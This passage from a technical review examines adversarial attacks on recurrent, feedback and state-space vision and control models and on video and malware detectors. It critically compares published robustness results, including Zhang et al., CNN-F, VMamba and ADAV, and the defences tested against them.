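$V^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward without an attack, and $V^{\pi\circ\chi}$ is its expected total under attack $\chi$. $R$ is the largest expected reward in one step, $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and $\alpha$ measures how far the attack can change the action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit on lost reward is about twice the highest value of $V^{\pi}$, so it doesn't rule out the agent losing all its reward. Small changes to each action can add up over a long task, so the policy must be very smooth for the limit to guarantee much.

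Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared policies with and without memory more fully. They trained a neural network as the adversary, rewarding it whenever the agent did badly. The adversary needed no access to the agent's weights. Earlier attacks had mostly stopped two of the simulated robots from moving forward, but the learned adversary made them run backwards.

Training with this adversary alternates between improving the adversary against the current agent and improving the agent against the current adversary. This is related to the adversarial training used for image and video classifiers, but here the adversary learns to reduce reward over the whole task.

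The tests used four simulated robots that learn to walk, hop or run. For each training method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, picked the one with median robustness, and attacked it in six ways. They tried the two strongest kinds of attack with many settings. The table gives the average reward under the most damaging attack, with the number of values in the robot's state in brackets.

| Policy and training | Hopper (11) | Walker2d (17) | Ant (111) | HalfCheetah (17) |
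|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, ordinary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| LSTM, ordinary | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Feedforward, with adversary | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| LSTM, with adversary | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| Feedforward, with smoothness penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| LSTM, with adversary and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection. The ordinary agents, both LSTM and feedforward, earned rewards between about 2,800 and 7,100 without an attack and lost most of this under attack. After training with the adversary, the LSTM did better than the feedforward policy on all four robots. The gap on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between test runs, but the gaps on the other three robots are too large for that variation to explain. However, each result comes from a single agent, and agents trained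 the same way can differ a lot.

On Ant and HalfCheetah, smoothness mattered more than memory. A feedforward policy trained with only a smoothness penalty did better than an LSTM trained with the adversary. The most robust agents had memory and were trained with both the adversary and the penalty. Zhang and colleagues did not report a feedforward policy trained with both, so the results don't show how much of the best score came from memory.

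The attacks may also have been further from the worst case against LSTM agents than against feedforward ones. An optimal attack does at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, but an older attack did more damage than the learned one in four of the twelve tests on LSTM agents, compared with one of sixteen on feedforward agents. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary its own LSTM when it attacked recurrent agents, but the adversary may still not have learned to exploit the agents' memory fully.

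These agents all observed short lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than camera images. They could read their speed directly, whereas a vision model has to work it out from several frames. The results support memory as a defence for control systems, but they don't show that an LSTM on top of a CNN would resist an attack on the pixels.

### Keeping track of every state that could be true

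An agent can also use history to rule out states explicitly. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, gave the agent a set $M_t$ of all the states it could be in. After each action, the agent works out the set $M'_t$ of states it could have reached. It then keeps only those that are close enough to the new observation $\tilde{s}_{t+1}$:

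$$M_{t+1} = M'_t \cap B_\epsilon(\tilde{s}_{t+1})$$

The set $B_\epsilon$ contains every state within the attacker's perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of the observation. If an attacker can shift a robot's reported position by up to 2 metres, a report of 10 metres means the robot is between 8 and 12. The robot then drives forward 3 metres, so it is now between 11 and 15. If the next report is 16, the robot must also be between 14 and 18, which leaves 14 to 15.

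The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome over the set of possible states. If the agent knows the attacker's budget and how the world responds to its actions, the attacker can't push the true state out of the set and can only choose observations that keep the set as wide as possible.

Exact sets take too much computation for most tasks, so Sun and Zheng estimated them with an LSTM-based network that predicts several possible true states from past observations and actions. The network can leave out the true state, so the guarantee no longer holds. They trained it on random actions and random attacks, and they describe an attacker who manipulates the agent's belief as an open problem.

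They tested this method on a game in which the agent moves across a continuous grid towards gold and avoids a bomb. The observations were positions, not images. With the larger of two budgets, the agent averaged between 114 and 177 points under three attacks, while an ordinary agent without memory averaged between −53 and 98. In a further test with one of the attacks, the memory-based prediction scored 46 without the worst-case rule, the worst-case rule scored −71 without memory, and the two combined scored 176. Each average covers only ten games, and the scores varied widely.

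Sun and Zheng also tested agents that play Pong and another Atari game, Freeway, from raw pixels, but with a different defence. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images, cleaned each picture before the agent chose an action. Under the strongest attack on Pong, cleaning alone raised the score from −21, the lowest possible, to 18.8, and adding the worst-case rule raised it only to 19.3. Cleaning works because pixel noise produces pictures that the game never would, whereas a false position on the grid usually looks like a real one. The pixel tests therefore don't show whether memory of earlier frames protects an agent that acts on images.

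### Liquid networks in flight

Researchers have flown recurrent policies on real drones, but two of the main flight tests measured how well the policies cope with new surroundings and irregular timing, not with an adversary. Both used liquid networks, a kind of recurrent model whose state changes in continuous time. An LSTM makes one update per input and normally has no information about how much time has passed. Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, used a version that includes the elapsed time $t$ directly:

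$$h(t) = \sigma(-f\,t) \odot g + \big(1 - \sigma(-f\,t)\big) \odot q$$

Small networks compute $f$, $g$ and $q$ from the current input and state, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When $f$ is positive, the state moves from $g$ towards $q$ over time.

Quach and colleagues trained drones to fly towards a coloured target, then turn left if it was red and right if it was blue. A CNN encoded each camera image, and either a liquid network or an LSTM turned the encodings into flight commands. They trained the policies only in a realistic simulation of one indoor room. They then tested them in the simulation and in the real room, and tested two of them on an outdoor lawn as well.

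| Recurrent part | Training images per second | Simulated room | Real room | Outdoor lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 1 to 10, varied | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| Liquid | 3 | 79% | 55% | – |
| Liquid | 9 | 64% | 55% | – |
| LSTM | 3 | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

Each real-world percentage is based on 40 attempts. Varied timing in training accounts for part of the best model's lead, so the fairest comparison is between the liquid network and the LSTM that were both trained at 3 images per second. They did about equally well in simulation, but in the real room the liquid network succeeded in 22 attempts and the LSTM in 5. The LSTM was also about 25 times larger than the liquid networks, which may have made it more likely to learn details specific to the simulation.

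Both designs are recurrent, so the tests show that the type of memory can matter in new surroundings, but not whether a policy with memory copes better than one without. Sunlight and unfamiliar backgrounds may be difficult, but they are not equivalent to an attack, because nobody chose them to make this particular network fail.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, studied timing more closely, using a drone that avoids obstacles with LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, instead of a camera. In their model, the share of the old state that survives an update depends on the time since the last one:

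$$\alpha_k = e^{-(\omega_k + \lambda_k)\,\Delta t_k}$$

$\Delta t_k$ is the elapsed time in seconds, $\omega_k$ is the rate at which the state moves towards a new target, and $\lambda_k$ is an extra rate of forgetting. If the two rates add up to 3, an update after a thirtieth of a second keeps about 90% of the old state and an update after a fifth of a second keeps 55%. Either way, about 5% remains after one second. A memory that keeps 90% at every update regardless of timing would have about 4% left after a second at 30 updates per second, but 59% at 5 updates per second, so the agent would then be steering by out-of-date information.

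Huang and colleagues trained the policies at about 30 updates per second and then disturbed the timing in simulation. They compared LNN-Fly with a standard liquid network, an LSTM, and a version of LNN-Fly that always assumes a thirtieth of a second has passed between updates. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 20.

| Updates per second | New LiDAR data | LNN-Fly | Fixed time step | Standard liquid | LSTM |
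|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Every update | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | Every fifth update | 18 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| 8 | Every fifth update | 13 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 | Every update | 12 | 5 | 10 | Failed |
| Alternating between 30 and 8 | Every third update | 17 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Alternating between 30 and 5 | Every third update | 14 | 7 | 14 | Failed |

The LSTM performed well with regular timing but was the worst of the models with delays. The results for LNN-Fly and the standard liquid network never differed by more than three flights, so the study gives little evidence that LNN-Fly's own design improves tolerance to changes in timing. Most of its advantage over the LSTM probably comes from accounting for elapsed time, which the standard liquid network also does. LNN-Fly completed all 20 real indoor flights at 2 metres per second without a collision, but Huang and colleagues did not fly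 the other models for comparison.

They also warn that LNN-Fly succeeds much less often when obstacles move fast, because it cannot predict their motion. A model that tolerates irregular updates is therefore not necessarily robust to rapid motion.

The delays in these tests followed a fixed schedule, but an attacker who could delay the sensor data would choose the worst moments. LNN-Fly's forgetting rate $\lambda_k$ depends on the current sensor data and tends to rise near sudden hazards, so an attacker might manipulate it with false data, as they might a GRU's update gate. Huang and colleagues tested neither kind of attack.

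## Recurrence inside a single image: feedback networks and state-space models

A model can be recurrent even when its input is a single image. A feedback network processes the same image several times and carries information from one pass to the next. A visual state-space model scans the patches of an image as a sequence. Researchers have attacked both kinds with altered still images, but the results may not apply to video.

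In a video, memory can help because earlier frames may be clean. When an attacker alters a still image, every pass of a feedback network starts from the same altered pixels, so extra passes add no new evidence. Any protection has to come from what the network learned in training about how images normally look.

### A loop that compares the image with the network's own guess

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, added such a loop to a CNN and called the result CNN-F. It works as follows:

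1. The first few layers turn the image into features $\hat{h}$.
2. The remaining layers compute a score for each class, $\hat{y}$. The network also records which of its units were active, and which position had the highest value in each pooling window. This record is $\hat{z}$.
3. A feedback path runs the layers in reverse and generates the features $g$ that the network would expect from those scores and that record.
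4. The network moves $\hat{h}$ part of the way towards $g$ and repeats the process from step 2.

The reverse step and the update are

$$g(\ell-1) = W^{\top}(\ell)\,\big(\hat{z}(\ell) \odot g(\ell)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_{t+1} = \hat{h}_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - \hat{h}_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $W^{\top}$ applies the layer's filters in reverse and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, the update matches the leaky memory of the 40-frame example, with a retention of 0.9. The new content, however, is the network's own expectation instead of a new frame. After two passes, the original features still have a weight of 81%. CNN-F also adjusts its later layers towards the generated features in the same way.

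CNN-F is designed to reach self-consistency, in which the features, the label and the record are each the most probable given the other two. If the first predicted label is wrong, the loop could generate features of the wrong class and reinforce the mistake. To limit this risk, CNN-F feeds back the scores of all classes instead of a single label.

Huang and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, without adversarial training. The network resisted gradient attacks better than the same CNN without feedback, and later passes corrected some of the first pass's mistakes. These attacks targeted only the output of the first pass. An end-to-end attack, which computes gradients through all the passes, was weaker. The researchers explain that the unrolled network is much deeper and that some of its units switch abruptly, so the attacker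 has to approximate their gradients.

A well-optimised end-to-end attack should damage the final answer at least as much as an attack that doesn't use the feedback loop. The end-to-end attack did less damage, which suggests that its optimisation was failing and that CNN-F may be less robust than these tests indicate.

Huang and colleagues then combined the loop with adversarial training. They used one feedback pass on Fashion-MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range on Fashion-MNIST and by up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, uses only the network's outputs to estimate how to change the image. The table shows accuracy, using the prediction from the last pass for CNN-F.

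| Dataset | Network | No attack | Gradient attack, first pass | Gradient attack, all passes | Gradient-free, first pass | Gradient-free, all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN | 89.97% | 77.09% | – | 87.33% | – |
| | CNN-F | 89.87% | 79.19% | 78.34% | 87.10% | 87.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | 79.09% | 42.31% | – | 66.61% | – |
| | CNN-F | 78.68% | 48.90% | 49.35% | 68.75% | 51.46% |

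Under the most damaging attack on each network, CNN-F was more accurate than the CNN by 1.3 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 6.6 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results also give reason for caution, because the gradient-free attack lowered CNN-F's accuracy by a further 17 points when it went through all the passes, to well below the CNN's accuracy under the same kind of attack. The gradient attack was no more effective when it went through all the passes.

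This pattern suggests gradient masking, because the approximated gradients may miss a weakness that the gradient-free attack can find. The advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore be smaller than 6.6 points. Some of it may also come from CNN-F's training rather than its feedback loop. Unlike standard adversarial training, CNN-F's training included clean images and rewarded the network for reconstructing clean features from attacked images.

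### Feedback that helps mostly during training

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether feedback still helps once training is over. They added three feedback loops to VGG16, a standard CNN, along with connections between neighbouring positions in the same layer. At each pass, a layer's response $R$ is the sum of the ordinary input $F$ from below and a correction $K$ computed from the previous pass:

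$$R_t = F_t + K_{t-1}$$

Yan and colleagues trained the network with four feedback passes, then tested it both with all four and with only the first, which has no correction. With only the first pass, the network had the same structure and number of parameters as VGG16.

| Test images | VGG16 | Trained with feedback, first pass only | Trained with feedback, all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet photos | 71.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
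| Strong random noise | 13.0% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 42.5% | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Partly hidden vehicles | 34.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Almost all the improvement appeared in the first pass, which accounted for 4.7 of the 5.4 points gained under adversarial noise. Training with feedback had made the features of different classes easier to separate, even in early layers. Feedback doesn't guarantee a large benefit, since two other VGG-based networks with feedback gained only 0.2 and 1.1 points under adversarial noise.

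Yan and colleagues generated their adversarial noise with a single gradient-sign step, which can greatly overstate robustness. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024), ResNet-50 kept 30.5% accuracy after a single step that changed pixels by up to 8 levels, but less than 0.1% after repeated steps that changed them by at most 4 levels in total. Yan and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about noise and hidden objects than about determined attackers.

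If a CNN+LSTM is trained as a whole, any robustness it shows might come from the LSTM improving how the CNN learns to encode each frame, even if the hidden state adds little at test time. Researchers could check this by resetting the hidden state before every frame. The video comparisons described earlier don't separate this training effect from the hidden state's effect at test time.

### Scanning an image patch by patch

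VMamba, one of the main visual state-space models, cuts an image into patches and runs a state-space update over them. In its standard form, the update is

$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t, \qquad \bar{A} = \exp(\Delta A)$$

Here $t$ is a position in the scan, not a moment in time, and $x_t$ is the content of the patch at that position. The model computes $B$, $C$ and the step size $\Delta$ from the input, while $A$ is the same for every image. The step size works much like a gate. If $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and a step size of 2 keeps 14%.

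VMamba scans the image in four directions, so a patch near the end of one scan is near the start of another. This should reduce the dependence on the last position that Wang and colleagues found in models with a single scan. Malik and colleagues tested this by removing more and more pixels towards the end of a scan. VMamba performed well, but so did ConvNeXt, a modern CNN with no scan.

Malik and colleagues also attacked these models with repeated gradient steps. The table gives accuracy under attacks that did not restrict the perturbation's frequencies. Swin is a transformer that compares patches within local windows, and T, S and B stand for the tiny, small and base sizes.

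| Model | Type | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 29.68% | 2.04% | 0.08% |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 20.18% | 1.60% | 0.02% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 30.10% | 3.98% | 0.08% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 31.02% | 6.24% | 0.18% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 12.60% | 1.86% | 0.00% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 30.14% | 9.76% | 0.70% |
| VMamba-T | State-space | 24.00% | 5.16% | 0.28% |
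| VMamba-S | State-space | 32.54% | 10.90% | 0.84% |
| VMamba-B | State-space | 33.10% | 9.88% | 0.40% |

When the attack was limited to 1 level, ResNet-50 did better than VMamba-T. At 2 levels, VMamba was more accurate than ConvNeXt at every size, but it still misclassified about nine in ten images or more. At 4 levels, every model's accuracy was below 1%. The ranking therefore changes with the limit, and none of the models has useful protection against this attack without adversarial training.

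ConvNeXt-T is the fairer baseline for VMamba-T because the two are about equally accurate on clean ImageNet photos (81.9% and 82.3%). According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that vision transformers were more robust often came from unfair comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs.

The models' ranking also depended on the kind of perturbation. When Malik and colleagues allowed only fine-grained changes of up to 8 levels, ResNet-50 kept 16.4% accuracy, VMamba-T 5.7% and ConvNeXt-T 4.4%. With only broad, smooth changes of the same size, all three stayed above 88%, and VMamba-T was the most accurate. Under artificial motion blur, which no attacker had optimised, VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T both made about 65% as many errors as ResNet-50, so the scan gave VMamba-T no visible advantage over ConvNeXt-T.

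Perturbations also transferred between the two newer designs. Malik and colleagues used an iterative momentum attack to compute perturbations on ConvNeXt-T, which lowered VMamba-T's accuracy to 47.0% but left ResNet-50 at 69.5%. An attacker without access to a state-space model could therefore use a modern CNN as a substitute. In this test, the convolutions that ConvNeXt shares with ResNet mattered less than whatever else it shares with VMamba.

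### Does the scan make VMamba harder to attack?

*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) compared VMamba with transformers but not with CNNs. VMamba was much more accurate under an attack with five gradient steps and a limit of 1 level. VMamba-B kept 33.8% accuracy, while the transformer Swin-B kept 21.6%.

Du and colleagues then repeated the attack on VMamba while blocking the gradient through one part of the update at a time. Blocking $A$ changed nothing. Since $A$ doesn't depend on the image, no gradient reaches the pixels through it. This is a simpler explanation than the one they gave, that the attack has difficulty estimating $A$'s gradient. Blocking $B$ or $C$ weakened the attack on VMamba-B, as expected when an attacker loses useful information.

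Blocking the gradient through $\Delta$ made the attack stronger on VMamba-B, whose accuracy fell from 33.8% to 23.2%, close to Swin-B's 21.6% under the ordinary attack. Accuracy also fell for VMamba-S but rose for VMamba-T. Du and colleagues interpreted the drops as evidence that $\Delta$ helps defend the model. But if removing part of the gradient strengthens an attack, that part was a poor guide to finding adversarial examples, which is another sign of gradient masking. Most of VMamba-B's apparent advantage over Swin-B may therefore come from the weakness of the ordinary attack.

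Du and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate along the scan. In their tests, removing pixels scattered across the image harmed VMamba more than removing the same number in complete patches. However, scattered removal harmed Swin even more, and Swin has no scanned state, so accumulation can't be the whole explanation.

They found VMamba most vulnerable to altered patches near the centre of the picture and suggested that this is because its scans tend to end there. But VMamba scans row by row and column by column from opposite ends, so each scan reaches the centre about halfway through. The central patches could matter more because photographs usually have their subject there, but Swin did not show the same regular pattern.

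### What adversarial training does to a state-space model

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, trained five models on attacked images. They fed each CIFAR-10 image to the models as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. S4, DSS and S5 use the same state update for every input, while Mamba adjusts its update to the input. Mega combines a fixed update with attention, which lets it compare distant positions directly.

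The training methods tested included PGD-AT, which trains on attacked images, and TRADES, which also penalises differences between predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with a limit of about 8 levels.

| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD-AT | AutoAttack, PGD-AT | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES |
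|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.78% | 64.67% | 30.90% | 63.91% | 30.55% |
| DSS | 76.03% | 64.92% | 31.65% | 65.08% | 32.55% |
| S5 | 70.32% | 53.93% | 28.89% | 57.68% | 26.56% |
| Mamba | 72.59% | 58.69% | 33.07% | 60.93% | 29.87% |
| Mega | 79.08% | 72.54% | 25.79% | 71.01% | 37.50% |

With ordinary training, all five models scored below 1% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training improved their robustness but considerably reduced their clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues concluded that attention gives the best balance. This fits the TRADES results, but after PGD-AT, Mega had the lowest accuracy of the five under AutoAttack. Mega also overfitted during PGD-AT. Its accuracy under a ten-step attack peaked at 40.5% and then fell to 30.7% as training continued.

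Accuracy under a single attack can be misleading. After PGD-AT on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, S4 correctly classified 99.9% of images under the ten-step attack, but only 53.3% of clean images and 0.3% under AutoAttack. It had learned to recognise the training attack, but not to classify digits reliably.

To explain why models without attention gain less, Qi and colleagues derived limits on the output error. For an input sequence of length $L$, the lower limit is

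$$\mu^2 c_1 \sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}|\bar{\lambda}_i^{\min}|\Big](\bar{C}_j\bar{B}_j)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y'-y\rVert^2$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the outputs before and after the attack, $\mu$ is the average perturbation and $c_1$ is a positive constant. The product contains the smallest decay factor at each step, much as the Jacobian product did for recurrent video models. $\bar{B}$ and $\bar{C}$ set how strongly inputs enter the state and how strongly the state affects the output. Qi and colleagues argue that a fixed update can't avoid this minimum error, which grows with the length of the sequence.

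The limit is less restrictive than it appears. If the decay factor is always 0.9 and $\bar{C}\bar{B} = 1$, the sum is 9.85 after 40 steps and only 10 after 1,000. An attacker can also make $\mu$ zero by raising some pixels and lowering others by the same amount, which removes the lower limit.

For Mamba, Qi and colleagues argue that the error can explode because $\bar{B}$ becomes infinite as the step size $\Delta$ approaches zero. The full expression doesn't support this:

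$$\bar{B} = (\Delta A)^{-1}\big(\exp(\Delta A) - I\big)\,\Delta B$$

As the step size $\Delta$ approaches zero, the inverse grows without limit, but the term in brackets shrinks at the same rate. With $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the expression reduces to $1 - e^{-\Delta}$, which is about 0.01 when $\Delta$ is 0.01, so the input has almost no effect on the model.

Their measurements are more convincing. They measured the difference between the features of clean and attacked images before and after each component. In Mamba trained with TRADES, the state-space component made this difference more than 40 times larger, a far greater increase than in the models with fixed updates. Attention and ordinary linear layers reduced it. Mamba's scan can therefore amplify a perturbation, even though the proposed explanation fails.

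Qi and colleagues also added a small learned scaling step after the state-space component, but its benefit depended on the training method. With TRADES, it raised DSS's accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.55% to 37.56%, about the same as Mega's, while with PGD-AT it lowered DSS's accuracy from 31.65% to 28.48%.

Qi and colleagues' main comparison includes no CNN. As a rough comparison, Huang and colleagues' baseline, an adversarially trained CNN, kept 42.3% accuracy under a gradient attack with nearly the same budget, while S4 and Mamba kept about 36% after PGD-AT. The networks and attacks differed, so these results don't establish that CNNs are better, but they also don't support the claim that recurrence makes adversarial training more effective.

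### From scanned images to video

Newer work has not closed the gap in evidence between images and video. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) found that visual Mamba models remained competitive on unfamiliar kinds of images, but it tested natural changes rather than attacks. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of attacks on a video classifier built from state-space layers. The closest evidence is the attack by Bouzidi and colleagues on the state-space tracker Samba.

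VMamba's results are especially hard to apply to a live camera, because the model has the whole image before it starts and can scan it from both ends. A live video model can't scan backwards from future frames. If it bases its answer on its latest state, it may depend heavily on the last inputs, as the single-scan models did. To measure how memory affects robustness on video, researchers would have to attack the same state-space model once with clean earlier frames and once with its state reset.

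## Defending models that process sequences

Memory alone doesn't reliably protect a model, so researchers have built separate defences for models that process sequences. Some simplify the input, some check whether the output is consistent over time, and others train the model on attacked videos. A few studies try to prove that no change within a given limit can alter the model's output. Most of the video defences protect 3D CNNs or detectors that process one frame at a time, and the widest comparison on recurrent networks comes from malware detection.

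### Merging inputs with the same meaning

In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues protected an LSTM that detects malware from a program's system calls. The attacker adds calls until the LSTM classifies the malware as harmless.

Windows often has several calls that do the same job. For example, HttpSendRequestA and HttpSendRequestW both send a web request, but malware uses the first more often, so the second looks less suspicious. Sequence squeezing removes this advantage by treating both as the same call:

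1. Represent each of the 314 call types by 32 numbers, so that calls with similar uses have similar numbers.
2. Merge the two closest calls or groups, and repeat until 157 groups remain.
3. Replace every call in the program's record with the call nearest the centre of its group.
4. Run the unchanged classifier on the original record and on the squeezed one. If the two scores differ by more than 0.18, treat the program as malicious.

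Rosenberg and colleagues compared squeezing with several other defences. Without a defence, the white-box and black-box attacks fooled the LSTM almost every time. The table gives the share of attacked programs each defence caught and the accuracy on unattacked programs.

| Defence | White-box, defence ignored | Black-box | Best adaptive attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 91.81% |
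| Sequence squeezing | 86.96% | 48.57% | 38.76% | 90.81% |
| Nine LSTMs on overlapping windows | 86.27% | 56.79% | 22.72% | 92.27% |
| Label of the most similar training program | 88.78% | 56.12% | 11.68% | 87.85% |
| Search for call patterns found only in attacks | 75.36% | 75.38% | 11.65% | 91.81% |
| Adversarial training | 48.32% | 12.39% | 11.16% | 91.81% |

According to the abstract, the paper's methods cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%, but only against attackers who ignore the defence. The adaptive attack on squeezing perturbs the original and squeezed records together and adds only calls that squeezing leaves unchanged. More than 60% of these attacks succeeded, even though each was limited to ten rounds. Squeezing was still the best of the defences against an adaptive attacker.

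Most of the defences caught more white-box attacks than black-box ones, although a white-box attacker knows more. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that perturbations that transfer between models differ from those that don't. A white-box attack may also stop once it barely fools one classifier, and a small change to the input can then undo it. High scores in the first column are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

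Squeezing doubles the prediction time and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The paper's appendix gives the undefended LSTM's accuracy as 98.26% rather than 91.81%, so the absolute accuracies are uncertain. The ensemble takes nine times as long to train and run. Its first window covers calls 1 to 140 and its last covers calls 91 to 230, so an attacker who adds calls between positions 91 and 140 can affect all nine LSTMs.

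### What would count as the same in video

Unlike system calls, which can do exactly the same job as each other, two frames rarely contain exactly the same scene. The simplest equivalent of squeezing for frames is to round colours so that nearby pixel values become equal. With 7 bits per colour, each group contains two neighbouring values, and a change of 8 levels moves a pixel four groups away. With 4 bits, each group contains 16 values, and the same change disappears for about half of the pixels but grows to 16 levels for the other half. Rounding doesn't reliably erase a perturbation, though it may disrupt the pattern that makes it effective.

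Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, used rounding to detect attacks on the object detector YOLOv3. They ran the detector on each frame and on a rounded copy, then measured how much the detected boxes differed. In one test with an optimised attack, this method correctly classified frames as attacked or clean 83.8% of the time when rounding to 7 bits and 59.2% when rounding to 3 bits. Coarse rounding probably also changed the detections on clean frames.

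A defence that treats neighbouring frames as equivalent fails when objects move fast. For example, a filter that replaces each pixel with its median over three consecutive frames would remove a ball that moves 33 pixels between frames and is less than 33 pixels wide, because the ball covers any given pixel in at most one of the three frames. A temporal median also did not help against attack in tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, where attacks with repeated gradient-sign steps succeeded on 94.6% of correctly classified videos with the filter and 93.0% without it. Rotating the frames was the most effective of the six simple transformations in their table, but it lowered the rate only to 79.4%.

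A closer equivalent of sequence squeezing for a CNN+LSTM would group the frame encodings that enter the LSTM. The groups would have to be wide enough to keep a perturbed encoding in its original group, but narrow enough to separate a ball's positions in consecutive frames. Rapid motion makes encodings change more between frames but doesn't make an attacked encoding easier to recognise.

### Comparing detections over time

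Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, introduced ADAV, which protects a car's detector against patches that make objects disappear. The detector, YOLOv5s, produces 25,200 candidate boxes for every frame. ADAV compares them with the output from half a second earlier:

1. Calculate the mean squared difference between the two outputs.
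2. If it is below a threshold, accept the new output and store it for later comparisons.
3. If it is above the threshold, use gradients to find the pixels that contributed most to the difference.
4. Mask the regions that stand out, run the detector again, and store the new output instead.

The difference between two frames averaged 25.5 when both were clean and 46.9 when the later one contained a patch. Mu tested ADAV on 100 driving videos and on attacked copies of them. ADAV raised the detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.22 to 0.36 when a patch was present, but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.44 on clean video. It also reduced the speed on clean video from 63 to 56 frames a second. When it had to remove a patch, it processed only 20 frames a second, too slow for video recorded at 30.

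For large patches, ADAV detected 95% of attacked frames, 83% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 88%. Together, these figures imply that it raised an alarm on roughly one in five frames without a patch. Fast motion is a likely cause of these false alarms. An object moving at 1,000 pixels a second travels 500 pixels between the two frames that ADAV compares. YOLO's candidate boxes belong to particular places in the picture, so the object disappears from one set of boxes and appears in another. A sudden camera turn shifts every object between boxes in the same way.

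Mu argues that a false alarm may do no harm, because a clean frame may have no regions that stand out. This is plausible when the lighting changes across the whole picture. But if a pedestrian runs into view, the pedestrian's pixels may contribute most to the difference, and ADAV could mask them. The small loss of average precision on clean video doesn't rule this out, because such events are rare in ordinary driving.

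A consistent attack can also pass the check. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian 90% confidence, and the check raises an alarm only when confidence falls by more than 30 percentage points in half a second. A perturbation that removes 10 points every half second lowers confidence to 10% in four seconds without raising an alarm, because each altered output becomes the reference for the next comparison. ADAV may be vulnerable to this, because it missed 48% of the frames with smaller patches, and a patch on an approaching sign starts small. Mu did not test an adaptive attack, and ADAV also assumes that the first half second of video is clean.

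Li and Velipasalar used time differently. They compared each frame with its rounded copy, not with earlier frames, and required the mismatch to last for three frames. If $D_t$ is the mismatch at frame $t$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, the intended rule raises an alarm when

$$\min(D_{t-2},\, D_{t-1},\, D_t) > \theta$$

The published formula instead multiplies the signs of $D-\theta$. Taken literally, it also raises an alarm when only one of the three frames exceeds the threshold, because the two negative signs cancel.

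Fast motion should cause fewer false alarms here than in ADAV, because both versions of a frame contain every object in the same place. The distance measure gives small boxes less weight, since rounding often changes the detection of small objects. This weighting could make an attack that hides a distant pedestrian harder to notice.

The three-frame rule raised detection accuracy for the optimised attack from 72.1% to 85.4%. The true gain may be much smaller, because accuracy was about 84% in the paper's single-frame test of what appears to be the same method. Some hijackings would also end before the rule raised an alarm, since Jia and colleagues hijacked tracks by altering two to three frames on average, and sometimes only one.

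Optical flow offers a way to allow for motion. According to Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, a method called AdvIT estimates the flow between consecutive frames to detect attacked ones. A check of this kind can predict the current frame from the previous one:

$$\hat{x}_t(p) = x_{t-1}\big(p - u(p)\big)$$

Here $u(p)$ is the estimated movement that brought a point to pixel $p$. The check compares the model's outputs for the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$ and the real frame $x_t$. Steady motion causes little mismatch because the prediction accounts for it. A sudden blur or an object that emerges from behind another can cause a false alarm because the previous frame lacks the information needed to predict it. A printed patch can pass the check because it moves with the object it is on, so the predicted frame contains it too.

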